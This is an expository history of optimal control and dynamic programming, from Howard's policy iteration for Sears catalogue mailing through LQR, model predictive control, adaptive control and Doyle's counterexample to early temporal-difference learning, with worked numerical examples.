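In the 1950s the retailer Sears, Roebuck wanted to work out which customers to send its catalogues to. Howard (2002), who worked on the problem around the time of his doctorate, recalls a model with about 50 states and one transition each season. The reward was the marginal profit from a customer less the cost of the catalogues mailed. The transition probabilities came from special runs of the company's Addressograph system, which used metal plates to print addresses. Value iteration on a vacuum-tube computer was slow but affordable.

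The best policy accounted for how a mailing would change a customer's later state as well as for the immediate expected profit, so it did not maximise the immediate profit. The model predicted that this policy would raise profits from the catalogue business by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year. Sears tried it on a closely monitored group of customers and then on all of them, and the results came close to the predictions.

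The experience made Howard suspect that one could get to the best policy without so many sweeps. After about six months he had a method, policy iteration, which he published in a book in 1960. It alternates between two steps:

- Evaluation: solve the Bellman equation for the current policy. This equation has no maximum in it, so it is a set of linear equations with one unknown per state.
- Improvement: in each state, switch to the action that looks best according to those values. If no switch helps, stop.

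Suppose the machine's owner starts with a policy of never repairing, which gives a good machine a value of 13.33 and a worn one a value of 0. Repairing a worn machine once and then returning to that policy would give $-5 + 0.5 \times 13.33 = 1.67$, which is more than 0, so the owner switches to repairing when worn. Repairing a good machine would also give 1.67, which is less than 13.33, so the owner keeps running it. The values of good and worn machines under the new policy, $g$ and $w$, satisfy $g = 10 + 0.25g + 0.25w$ and $w = -5 + 0.5g$, which gives 14 and 2. No further switch raises either value. Policy iteration has found the exact answer after one change of policy, while value iteration only approaches it.

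Switching to the new policy never lowers the value of any state. Following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards gives every state at least its old value, and by repeating the argument, the same holds for any number of steps. Since there are finitely many policies and each round with a real improvement produces a better one, the process must end. The values then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so the policy is optimal.

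However, each evaluation requires solving a system of linear equations, one for each state. This is easy for 50 states and impractical for millions. Later researchers therefore combined the two methods by replacing the exact evaluation with a few sweeps over the states.

Sears regarded the study as confidential, so Howard had to explain his method with invented examples. In 1978 he knew of only one other significant application of MDPs, to metals futures, which was also confidential. He thought that people with suitable problems seldom knew the models, and that those who did know them seldom dealt with practical problems. In 2002 he was more hopeful, because a modern database could instantly supply the probabilities that had once taken so much labour to obtain. Yet in 2006, *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* reported that catalogue firms still invariably chose the customers most likely to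 order from the current catalogue, the mistake that the Sears model had corrected.

### The same problem as a linear program

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum, subject to linear constraints. The economist Alan Manne was among those who wrote sequential decision problems in this form around 1960. For discounted rewards, the program is to make the sum of the values as small as possible while keeping each value at least as large as every action would justify:

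$$\min_V \sum_s V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \ \text{ for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

Minimising gives the correct values, even though the aim is a large reward, because the constraints keep every value at or above the best that any policy can achieve. The machine example has four constraints, one for each row of its table. The minimum is again at 14 and 2, where the constraints for the optimal actions, running a good machine and repairing a worn one, hold exactly.

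Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual's unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. Starting from a good machine, the best policy has discounted counts of 1.6 runs and 0.4 repairs, so its total reward is $1.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 5 = 14$, as before. The dual is useful when there are limits on behaviour, because a limit such as a cap on repairs can be added as one more linear constraint. The problem then becomes a constrained MDP.

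### When two numbers are enough

For some problems, mathematicians proved what form the best policy takes, which left only a few numbers to compute. The best-known case is inventory control, where many businesses followed a rule with two levels, $s$ and $S$. When stock fell to $s$ or below, they ordered enough to bring it up to $S$, and otherwise they ordered nothing. Arrow and colleagues assumed a rule of this form and derived equations for the best two levels when demand is random, but they did not prove that no other kind of rule could do better. Herbert Scarf proved this in 1960 for a broad class of costs.

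Let $G(y)$ be the expected cost, from now on, of having $y$ units in stock just after ordering, including the price per unit but leaving out the fixed cost $K$ of placing an order. Suppose first that $K$ is zero. If $G$ is convex, so that its graph curves upwards like a bowl, it has a lowest point $S$ and the best policy is to order up to $S$ whenever the stock is lower. With a fixed cost, an order is worthwhile only if it lowers $G$ by more than $K$, and the level $s$ is where the two are equal:

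$$G(s) = G(S) + K.$$

For example, let $G(y) = 300 + (y-40)^2/10$ and $K = 40$. $G$ is lowest at $y = 40$, and $s$ is 20. With 25 units left, an order would save 22.5 but cost 40, so the manager should wait. With 15 left, it would save 62.5, so the manager should order 25 units.

In a problem with many periods, the fixed cost can spoil the bowl shape. $G$ might rise beyond $S$ and then dip again so deeply that it becomes worth ordering at some high stock level, which would break the rule. Scarf ruled this out by introducing a weaker property, $K$-convexity. A function $f$ has it if, for all $y \le y'$ and every $\theta$ between 0 and 1,

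$$f(\theta y + (1-\theta)y') \le \theta f(y) + (1-\theta)\,(f(y') + K).$$

When $K=0$, $K$-convexity is ordinary convexity. When $K$ is positive, the function may dip again, but the dips are too shallow to justify another order. *Stochastic Inventory Control*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the proof by working backwards from the last period, where the final cost is convex. Averaging over the possible demands and choosing the best order both preserve $K$-convexity, so if next period's cost is $K$-convex, this period's is too. Every period therefore has a best rule of the two-level form.

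If the stock can be anything from 0 to 999, a general policy is a table of 1,000 entries for each period. Scarf's result reduces each table to two numbers. *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem* established that a single pair is enough when the number of periods has no limit. But the proof covers only one product, with known, independent demand and customers who wait when stock runs out. According to the lecture notes, small changes in the assumptions can destroy such properties. Researchers later used reinforcement learning to train policies for inventory problems where no such theorem applies.

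### The curse of dimensionality

Bellman called the rapid growth in the number of states as variables are added the "curse of dimensionality". Suppose a factory has many machines, each good or worn, and a single crew that can repair one machine at a time. Two machines have four joint states, ten have 1,024, and fifty have about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$. A computer that updated a billion states a second would need 13 days to update every state once for fifty machines, and 40 trillion years for a hundred.

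Solving the equations faster doesn't reduce the number of states. Value iteration must update a value for each state, policy iteration must solve an equation for each, and the linear program needs a variable for each. The number of states multiplies with every stock or reservoir added to the problem. Five reservoirs with 100 water levels each have ten billion joint states, and if next month's rain depends on this month's, the state must also include this month's rainfall.

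The number of states can overstate a problem's difficulty, however, because it depends on how the problem is described. If each machine had its own repair crew, the owner could solve fifty separate problems with two states each. If the fifty machines are identical, only the number of worn ones matters, so 51 states are enough even with one crew. The Gittins index similarly removes the joint states from bandit problems, and the linear quadratic regulator needs no table even though its states are continuous. Where no such shortcut exists, an approximation is needed, as when Samuel scored checkers positions by a few of their features.

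### When the agent cannot see the state

All these methods assume that the agent knows which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, it receives only observations that give some evidence about the state. In 1965 the Swedish control engineer Karl Johan Åström showed how to turn such a problem into an ordinary MDP by treating the agent's belief, which is a probability for each possible state, as the state.

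After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\,p(s',o \mid s,a)}{\sum_{s''}\sum_s b(s)\,p(s'',o \mid s,a)},$$

where $p(s',o \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ and observing $o$. The new belief depends only on the old one, the action and the observation. The agent can therefore forget the rest of its history without losing anything relevant.

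Suppose the machine's owner can't see its condition but does see what each run earns. If a run earns 10, the machine was good when the run began and has since worn out with probability 0.5, so the owner's belief that it is good becomes 0.5. If a run earns 0, the machine is certainly worn, and the belief becomes 0. After a repair, the belief is 1. If the machine is known to be good at the start, the owner's belief is therefore always 1, 0.5 or 0, and the owner can solve a Bellman equation for these three values.

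| Probability that the machine is good | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | run | 13.64 |
| 0.5 | run | 7.27 |
| 0 | repair | 1.82 |

An owner who could see the machine's condition would expect 14 from a good one, so seeing the condition is worth 0.36. The buyer of a second-hand machine may start with any other belief about its condition. Repairing it straight away is worth 1.82 whatever its condition. Running it first is worth 13.64 if it is good but only 0.91 if it is worn, because a failed run delays the repair by one step. The buyer should run it first unless the probability that it is good is below 1 in 14, partly because a run also tests its condition.

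The values of these two options are straight lines when plotted against the belief, and the best value at each belief is given by the higher line. Edward Sondik showed in 1971 that something similar holds for every POMDP with a finite number of states, actions, observations and remaining steps, and he used this to compute exact solutions. But the number of lines can grow enormously with each further step. Even a noisy gauge on the machine would create endless possible beliefs, and a general belief about the factory with fifty machines consists of about $10^{15}$ probabilities.

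In principle, an owner who lacks the table can also use beliefs. The owner treats the unknown probability that a run wears out the machine as a hidden part of the state that never changes, and learns about it from each run. An optimal policy for this enlarged problem would explore exactly as much as was worthwhile, given the owner's initial beliefs. Computing such a policy is infeasible for most problems of practical size, so an agent without a model usually has to learn by cruder methods.

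## Optimal and adaptive control, 1956 to 1990

Operations researchers could often list a problem's states in a table, but control engineers worked with aircraft and chemical plants, whose speeds and temperatures vary continuously and rarely match the model exactly.

### Following a path or choosing one

An autopilot that holds a commanded altitude solves a tracking problem. The controller is given a reference path and has to reduce the difference between that path and the measured one. In optimal control, the engineer specifies only a total cost, and the best path is part of the answer. *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control* (Pesch and Plail, 2012) describes a military example from around 1950. The problem was to steer a fighter into a favourable position against an attacker in the least time, with no path known in advance to be the best one to track.

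Even when there is a target, minimising a cost can conflict with reaching it. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, considers material that passes through ovens, with a cost of $r$ times the squared error in the final temperature plus the squared heat input. Suppose a single oven moves the material's temperature halfway to the heat setting $u$. If the material starts at 0 and the target is 100, the cost is $r(u/2-100)^2+u^2$, which is lowest at $u = 200r/(r+4)$. With $r=36$, the best setting is 180 and the material comes out at 90. A tracking controller would treat the missing 10 degrees as an error, but supplying them would increase the heat term by more than it reduced the error term.

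### Pontryagin's principle: the best path from one start

In the spring of 1955, two Soviet Air Force colonels brought a problem about aircraft manoeuvres to the mathematician Lev Pontryagin in Moscow. His former student Gamkrelidze (2003), in *Discovery of the Maximum Principle in Optimal Control*, recalls that the problem involved five differential equations and three controls, two of which had limits. The classical calculus of variations looks for a path that no small change in either direction can improve. That test fails when the best action is at a limit, such as full thrust, because the pilot can change it in only one direction. Magnus Hestenes had written down a principle similar to the maximum principle at RAND in 1950, but according to Pesch and Plail he assumed controls without such limits.

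Let the state change at the rate $\dot x = f(x,u)$ and let cost build up at the rate $\ell(x,u)$. Pontryagin introduced a costate $\psi$, with one number for each state variable. It measures how much a small increase in that variable would reduce the cost still to come. In the usual case, one then defines

$$H = \psi \cdot f(x,u) - \ell(x,u).$$

On an optimal path, the action at every moment maximises $H$ over the allowed actions, and the costate changes at the rate $\dot\psi = -\partial H/\partial x$. Pontryagin, Gamkrelidze and Vladimir Boltyanskii published the first version of this result in 1956, for minimum-time problems.

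A small example in *Nonlinear control* (Glad, 2013) has $\dot x = u$, with $u$ between −1 and 1, and a cost rate of $x^2+u^2$. Then $H = \psi u - x^2 - u^2$ and $\dot\psi = 2x$. $H$ is largest at $u = \psi/2$, or at the nearer limit if $\psi/2$ is out of range. Starting from $x=3$, the optimal control is $u=-1$ for two units of time, which brings $x$ to 1, and then $u=-e^{-(t-2)}$, so that $x$ decays towards 0.

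This solution is an open-loop control, a schedule of actions by time. Suppose a gust moves $x$ from 2 to 2.5 at time 1. The schedule still slows $x$ down at time 2, so $x$ approaches 0.5, where cost accumulates forever.

Boltyanskii showed in 1958 that the maximum principle is in general only a necessary condition for optimality, so a path that satisfies it may not be optimal. Gamkrelidze had proved that the condition is also sufficient for linear minimum-time problems.

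### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation: a policy for every state

Dynamic programming gives an action for each state, which engineers call closed-loop or feedback control. Let $J(x)$ be the lowest possible cost from state $x$ onwards. Over a short time $h$, Bellman's reasoning gives

$$J(x) \approx \min_u\big[\ell(x,u)\,h + J(x + f(x,u)\,h)\big].$$

The last term is approximately $J(x) + J'(x)f(x,u)h$. Cancelling $J(x)$ and dividing by $h$ gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation:

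$$0 = \min_u\big[\ell(x,u) + J'(x)\,f(x,u)\big].$$

In Glad's example, when $|x| \le 1$, the solution is $J = x^2$ and the policy is $u=-x$. Otherwise, the solution is $J = |x|^3/3+|x|-1/3$ and the policy is full speed towards zero. After the gust, this policy moves $x$ at full speed for half a unit of time longer and brings it towards 0 as before.

At $x=3$ the cost-to-go $J$ has slope $J' = 10$, and the costate $\psi$ on Pontryagin's path starts at −10. Wherever $J$ is smooth, $\psi = -J'$. Pontryagin's principle therefore gives the slope of the cost-to-go along a single path, while the HJB equation gives the cost-to-go everywhere.

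For an aircraft with five state variables, Pontryagin's principle requires solving ten ordinary differential equations and searching for the initial costates that make the path end in the right place. Solving the HJB equation on a grid of states suffers from the curse of dimensionality. The best cost can also have corners, where $J'$ does not exist. *Calculus of Variations and Optimal Control* (Liberzon, 2011) explains how mathematicians later defined solutions that can have corners.

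Sometimes the principle does give a complete policy. Pesch and Plail describe a swinging object with $\ddot x + x = u$, where $u$ is again between −1 and 1 and the aim is to bring the object to rest in the least time. $H$ depends on $u$ only through the product $\psi_2 u$, so the best action is always at a limit and switches when $\psi_2$ changes sign. On a graph of velocity against position, all the switches lie on one curve. The policy applies −1 above the curve and +1 below it.

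### The linear quadratic regulator

If the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the actions have no limits, dynamic programming gives a formula. Let the next state be $ax+bu$ and the cost of each step $qx^2+ru^2$, without discounting. Suppose the cost of all later steps is $Kx^2$ for some number $K$. The cost from the present step is then

$$\min_u\big[qx^2+ru^2+K(ax+bu)^2\big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $ru + bK(ax+bu) = 0$, so

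$$u = -Lx, \qquad L = \frac{abK}{r+b^2K}.$$

Substituting this action leaves another multiple of $x^2$, with the coefficient

$$F(K) = q + \frac{a^2rK}{r+b^2K}.$$

The cost-to-go therefore stays quadratic however many steps remain. With no end point, $K$ must satisfy the Riccati equation, $K=F(K)$.

In the simplest case, the next state is $x+u$ and the cost is $x^2+u^2$. The equation becomes $K = 1 + K/(1+K)$, or $K^2-K-1=0$. Its positive solution is $K = (1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$, and the gain $L = K/(1+K)$ is about 0.618. Value iteration from $K=0$ converges to this $K$ quickly.

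| Steps left | $K$ | Gain for the present step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.615 | 0.615 |
| no limit | 1.618 | 0.618 |

From $x=10$, the best policy applies a control of −6.18, moves the state to 3.82 and has a total cost of 161.8. Moving the state straight to zero would have a cost of 200. The weights determine how strongly the controller acts. Raising $r$ from 1 to 100 reduces the gain to 0.095.

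With several state variables, $K$ becomes a symmetric matrix and the policy is still linear. For ten variables, $K$ has only 55 distinct entries, so the formula avoids the curse of dimensionality. Powell stresses that this depends heavily on the problem's special structure. The formula no longer holds if the action is limited, as in Glad's example, where the best policy is linear only near zero.

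### Noise and hidden states

Suppose a random disturbance $w$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ also affects the next state, making it $x+u+w$. The expected future cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[K(x+u+w)^2\big] = K(x+u)^2 + K\sigma^2,$$

apart from a constant. The extra term does not depend on $u$, so the best action is the same as without the disturbance. Replacing uncertain quantities with their expected values and then acting as if these were exact is called certainty equivalence. It is exactly optimal here, but not in general. A driver who expects a wall in 10 metres, give or take 5, should not plan to stop after exactly 10.

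It remains optimal when sensors are noisy, if the noise is Gaussian. Engineers call this the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem. Its solution uses a Kalman filter, named after Rudolf Kalman, which predicts the next state from the model and then corrects the prediction using the latest measurement. The controller applies the usual gain to the estimate $\hat x$:

$$u = -L\hat x.$$

The engineer can design the filter without knowing the cost and the gain without knowing the noise variances. This works because the filter accounts for the known effect of each action, so the action shifts the true state and the estimate equally and leaves the error between them unchanged. If the disturbance and the measurement noise both have variance 1 in the simple example, the variance of the prediction error satisfies the same equation as $K$. The filter should therefore correct its prediction by 0.618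 of the difference between the measurement and the prediction.

In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström note that engineers used linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control in aircraft design and the space programme, where good models were often available.

### Model predictive control

The LQR formula ignores the limits of real valves and motors, so many industrial controllers could not use it. In model predictive control (MPC), a computer instead finds, at each step, the sequence of actions that minimises the cost over the next few steps plus an estimate of the cost after that, subject to the limits. The controller carries out the first action, discards the others, measures the new state and plans again. Each plan is an open-loop path from one starting point, but replanning from each new measurement makes the procedure a form of feedback control. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement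 Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) traces the idea to optimal control and operations research in the 1960s and 1970s, and the name to chemical process control.

The estimate of later costs can be quite crude. In the simple LQR problem, suppose the planner uses $\tilde K$ instead of the correct 1.618.

| $\tilde K$ | Steps planned | Resulting gain | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | unlimited |
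| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.06% |

The estimate of 1 is 38% too low, but planning one step ahead with it gives a policy whose cost is only 3% above the minimum. Bertsekas explains this by showing that the planning step is equivalent to a step of Newton's method for solving the Riccati equation. Near the solution, the error after such a step is proportional to the square of the error before it.

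The first row of the table shows what happens when a controller plans too short a distance ahead. Acting adds an immediate cost and reduces only later costs, which this controller does not count, so it does nothing and the state never returns to zero. Sathiya Keerthi and Elmer Gilbert addressed stability theoretically in 1988. One way to guarantee stability is to estimate the costs beyond the planning horizon using the true future cost of a policy known to be stable.

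### Adaptive control: learning while steering

An aircraft responds differently to its controls at different speeds and altitudes, so in the 1950s engineers tried to build autopilots that adjusted themselves in flight. Adaptive control includes two approaches:

- An indirect controller estimates a model from data and then designs its control law from that model.
- A direct controller adjusts the control law itself, without estimating a model first.

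Suppose the next state is $x+bu$ and the controller starts with the LQR gain of 0.618, which is optimal for $b=1$, but the true value of $b$ is 2. From $x=10$, an action of −6.18 should move the state to 3.82 but moves it to −2.36. An indirect controller divides the change in the state, −12.36, by the action to get $b=2$. The Riccati equation for this model gives a new gain of 0.414. With noise, the controller would need to estimate $b$ from many steps.

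Direct control often starts from a reference model. In 1958 Philip Whitaker and colleagues at MIT proposed changing each control parameter $\theta$ in the direction that reduces the squared tracking error $e$. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, write this "MIT rule" as

$$\dot\theta = -k\,e\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial\theta}.$$

In the example, suppose the reference model requires each state to be 0.382 times the last. After each step, the controller adds $0.25\,e\,x$ to its gain, where $x$ is the state before the step and $e$ is the new state minus the required one. Starting from $x=1$, the gain falls from 0.618 to 0.464 after one step and then settles near 0.459, although a gain of 0.309 would match the reference model. The controller stops learning because the state has almost reached zero, where every gain produces nearly the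 same result. The parameters are sure to converge to the correct values only if the inputs keep varying enough to reveal them, a condition control theorists call persistent excitation.

Starting from $x=10$, the same rule changes the gain by −15.45 in one step and the state grows out of control. Scaling the adjustment by the size of the signals prevents this, but Annaswamy and Fradkov describe another cause of instability, a delay between measuring the error and correcting the parameter. From the 1960s, researchers therefore derived adjustment rules from a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that combines the tracking error and the parameter error. If this quantity never increases under the rule, neither error can grow without limit.

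These proofs assumed that only the parameters were unknown. In 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that disturbances and neglected dynamics could make such controllers unstable. A rule that responds to every error keeps changing the parameters even when no parameter value can remove the error. Engineers then modified the rules or made sure that the command signals varied enough.

Even with the correct gain of 0.309, the direct controller's LQR cost would be 6% higher than the LQR controller's for $b=2$, because the direct controller is designed to imitate the reference model. In 1992 Richard Sutton, Andrew Barto and Ronald Williams described reinforcement learning as direct adaptive optimal control. It also adjusts a policy from experience, but it does so to increase total reward rather than to follow a reference.

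### Dual control: steering and probing at once

Most adaptive controllers use certainty equivalence, treating the latest estimates as if they were correct. Suppose $b$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Its expected value is 0, so a certainty-equivalent controller acts as if its actions had no effect. It therefore does nothing, so it gets no information about $b$ and the state never changes. Without noise, any nonzero action would reveal $b$, and the controller could use the LQR policy from the next step.

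Feldbaum's dual control takes this value of information into account. An optimal action both steers the system and probes it, and uncertainty about its effects is also a reason for caution. If the estimate of $b$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the action that minimises the expected square of the next state is

$$u = -\frac{m}{m^2+v}\,x.$$

With $m=1$, the action is $-x$ if there is no uncertainty and $-x/2$ if $v=1$. A smaller action is safer, but with noise it also gives less information about $b$, so caution alone can slow learning.

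In principle, the exact solution comes from adding beliefs about the unknown parameters to the state, as in Åström's method for hidden states. But a linear system with five state variables and two controls has 35 unknown coefficients, and even a Gaussian belief about them can require 35 means and 630 variances and covariances. Including the five physical state variables brings the total to 670 continuous variables, and there is no equivalent of the Gittins index to split the problem into small parts.

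*Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) calls the exact dual control problem computationally intractable. Many approximations start with a cautious controller and add a term to its objective that rewards probing. The designer then has to choose how much value to place on information, which the exact solution would calculate.

### Doyle's counterexample

Even without adaptation, a controller should tolerate some error in its model. Engineers measure this tolerance with stability margins. The gain margin is the range of factors by which an action's real effect can differ from its modelled effect before the system becomes unstable. Bernhardsson and Åström give a range from one half to infinity for continuous-time LQR with standard weights, provided the controller measures the full state. The controller also tolerates a lag of up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle.

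In 1978 John Doyle, who was working for Honeywell, asked what margins LQG guarantees when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state. The abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads in full: "There are none." His example has two state variables:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1+x_2+w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m\,u + w.$$

The controller sees only $x_1$ plus noise of intensity 1. The disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$, and the cost rate is $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$. The design assumes $m=1$, while the real actuator may be slightly stronger or weaker. With $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$, Doyle's calculation shows that stability requires

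$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df} < m < 1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

For $q=\sigma=60$, both $f$ and $d$ are 10. The actuator's strength must then be between 0.92 and 1.01 times the assumed value, so an error of just over 1% can make the system unstable. As $q$ and $\sigma$ increase, both limits approach 1. In a version with time steps of 0.1 seconds, *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) reports limits of 0.9802 and 1.0007.

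The weakness comes from the assumption that allowed engineers to design the filter and the controller separately. The filter's calculation includes the effect of $u$, but the actuator applies $mu$. Each action therefore adds an error to the estimate that the controller uses for its next action, and the errors can grow. Engineers had often tried to make a design less sensitive by increasing the assumed disturbance or reducing the penalty on control. In this example, both changes reduce the margins. Doyle noted that small margins can also occur in systems that are stable without control.

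One remedy, loop transfer recovery, adds fictitious noise in chosen places when designing the filter. For suitable systems, this restores much of the margin that LQR has with full measurements, but the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise. In robust control, which developed in the 1980s, the engineer instead specifies a set of possible systems and designs one controller that must remain stable, or perform acceptably, for all of them. *Overview of the Field* describes this as a return to the concerns of early control theory, in which uncertainty had dominated design.

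Suppose the next state is again $x+bu$, the cost is $x^2+u^2$, and $b$ may be anywhere from 1 to 4. With a fixed gain $L$, each step multiplies the state by $1-bL$, so the total cost from $x$ is

$$\frac{1+L^2}{1-(1-bL)^2}\,x^2$$

as long as $|1-bL|<1$. The table compares the best gain for $b=1$ with the gain that minimises the worst cost over the whole range.

| Gain | Cost if $b=1$ | Cost if $b=4$ |
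|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | $1.618x^2$ | unlimited |
| 0.4 | $1.8125x^2$ | $1.8125x^2$ |

The robust gain costs 12% more if $b$ is 1, which is the price of remaining stable if it is 4.

Doyle's controller minimises its cost function, but that function does not account for stability under a slightly different model, so the optimisation can give up almost all of the margin for a small reduction in cost. An engineer who wants a margin has to include it in the objective or the constraints, or test for it afterwards. Robust control includes it explicitly, but its guarantee covers only the systems that the engineer thought to include. For example, the gain of 0.4 is safe for every $b$ from 1 to 4 but fails if $b$ is 5.

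## Learning values from experience, 1972 to 1997

Dynamic programming needs a model of the environment, and most adaptive controllers that worked without one only followed a reference signal. Between 1972 and 1997, researchers combined trial and error with the Bellman equation so that an agent could estimate values from its own experience.

### Klopf's pleasure-seeking neurons

This work began with an unusual theory of the brain. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972), Harry Klopf, who was doing research for the US Air Force, rejected the common view that living things mainly try to keep their internal conditions steady. He thought that they try to maximise something, and that each neuron does too. He reasoned by loose analogy that brains resemble societies, so neurons may resemble people, who seek pleasure. For a neuron, he took excitation to be pleasure and inhibition to be pain.

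Klopf's proposed mechanism applies Thorndike's law of effect to a single neuron. After the neuron fires, it waits a few hundred milliseconds or more. If further excitation arrives within about a second, the neuron strengthens the excitatory connections that made it fire. If inhibition arrives, it strengthens the inhibitory connections that were active at the time, so it becomes less likely to fire in the same situation.

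In 1977 the Air Force began funding a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to find out whether the theory had merit. Andrew Barto joined it as a postdoctoral researcher, and Richard Sutton, who had a degree in psychology, soon followed as a graduate student. Barto recalls in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, that parts of the theory did not hold up when they examined it. They kept the idea of a learner that maximises the sum of its rewards over time.

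They found that machine learning researchers had largely abandoned this idea, partly because they confused learning from rewards with the error correction of supervised learning. Barto gives the example of Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, who in 1954 simulated a network that learned from rewards, but whose next paper was about classifying patterns. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff even described their error-correcting method as trial and error.

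Two papers from 1977 had already come close to combining reward-based learning with dynamic programming. Ian Witten described a controller that learned to predict discounted costs in an MDP. He sketched a proof that its predictions would converge, but Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) concluded that the theorem was apparently false. Paul Werbos proposed a method he called heuristic dynamic programming. Barto, Sutton and Watkins wrote in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that they knew of no earlier suggestion that this kind of learning could approximate dynamic programming.

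### An actor and a critic

In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) tested their approach on a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. At each step the learner pushes the cart left or right. Its only feedback is a failure signal, which it receives when the pole falls past a critical angle or the cart hits the end of its track. Since thousands of pushes may come before a failure, this is a hard case of the credit-assignment problem.

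Donald Michie, who built MENACE, had worked on the same task with Roger Chambers in 1968. Their program, BOXES, divided the possible states into regions and, in each region, chose the push that had led to the longest average time before failure. It could therefore learn only after a failure.

The 1983 system had two parts, which researchers now call an actor and a critic. The actor holds the policy, and the critic learns to predict future reward from each state. Changes in the critic's prediction give the actor immediate feedback on each push. Once the critic has learned that a steep tilt usually ends in failure, a push that leads to a steep tilt lowers the prediction, and the actor becomes less likely to repeat that push, even if the pole is still up.

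BOXES could balance the pole for 72,000 time steps after 600 trials. The actor-critic system balanced it for more than 60,000 within 100 trials. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough. For both systems, the designers had to divide the states into suitable regions.

### The temporal-difference error

The critic's learning rule follows from the Bellman equation for the agent's current policy:

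$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t\,\big].$$

An agent without a model can't compute this average, but each step gives it one sample of the quantity inside the brackets. Let $V$ be its present estimates. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the difference between the sample and the estimate:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

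The agent then moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the sample, where $\alpha$ is called the step size:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t.$$

Suppose the owner of the factory machine always runs it, and estimates that a good machine is worth 12 and a worn one 0. If a run leaves the machine good, the error is $10 + 0.5 \times 12 - 12 = 4$. If the run wears it out, the error is $10 + 0 - 12 = -2$. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average error is 1 and the estimate tends to rise. At the correct value of 13.33, the errors are 3.33 and −3.33, which cancel on average.

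The actor uses the same error. Suppose the critic has learned the correct values for always running, 13.33 and 0, and the owner then tries repairing a worn machine. The error is $-5 + 0.5 \times 13.33 - 0 = 1.67$, so the actor makes repairing more likely even though the reward was negative. Howard's policy iteration computed the same 1.67 from the four-row table when it switched to repairing. In effect, the actor carries out the improvement step of policy iteration and the critic carries out the evaluation step, both a little at a time and from samples.

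Samuel's checkers program had also used later predictions to correct earlier ones. Barto was surprised that neither Samuel nor Bellman seems to have cited the other, although both did their main work on the subject in the 1950s. He suspects artificial intelligence had too little contact with control engineering and operations research.

### Why not wait for the outcome?

Sutton used a board game to illustrate why learning from a prediction, which researchers call bootstrapping, can be better than learning from the actual outcome, even though the prediction may be wrong. Suppose long experience shows that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. In one game a player reaches a position never seen before, then the bad position, and then wins by luck. A learner that waits for the outcome would conclude that the new position is a winning one. A temporal-difference (TD) learner would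 more sensibly give it a value near that of the bad position.

The example also shows when bootstrapping fails. If the bad position led to a win whenever the new one came before it, the outcome would be the better guide to the new position's value. But the chances of winning would then depend on how the player reached the bad position, so the state description would violate the Markov assumption.

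The two ways of learning are more closely related than they look. Keeping the estimates fixed, we can write the difference between the actual return and the estimate as

$$G_t - V(s_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\,\big[G_{t+1} - V(s_{t+1})\big] = \delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \gamma^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

A learner can therefore apply each TD error, as it arises, to all the states it has already visited, and the total change will be the same as if it had waited for the outcome. This spreads the computation over time and avoids storing every prediction. Sutton's method, TD($\lambda$), multiplies the change to a state visited $k$ steps earlier by a further factor of $\lambda^k$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. TD(1) is equivalent to waiting for the outcome, and TD(0) corrects only the latest prediction.

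Sutton compared values of $\lambda$ on a random walk along seven states in a row, A to G. Each walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A or G. The task is to predict the probability of finishing at G from each of the five inner states. Each inner state's probability is the average of its neighbours' probabilities, so the correct answers are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and ran two experiments.

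- In the first, each learner went through the same ten walks again and again until its predictions stopped changing. The average error was largest for $\lambda = 1$ and smallest for $\lambda = 0$.
- In the second, each learner saw the ten walks only once. Here $\lambda = 1$ was again the worst, at every step size that Sutton tried, but the best value was about 0.3.

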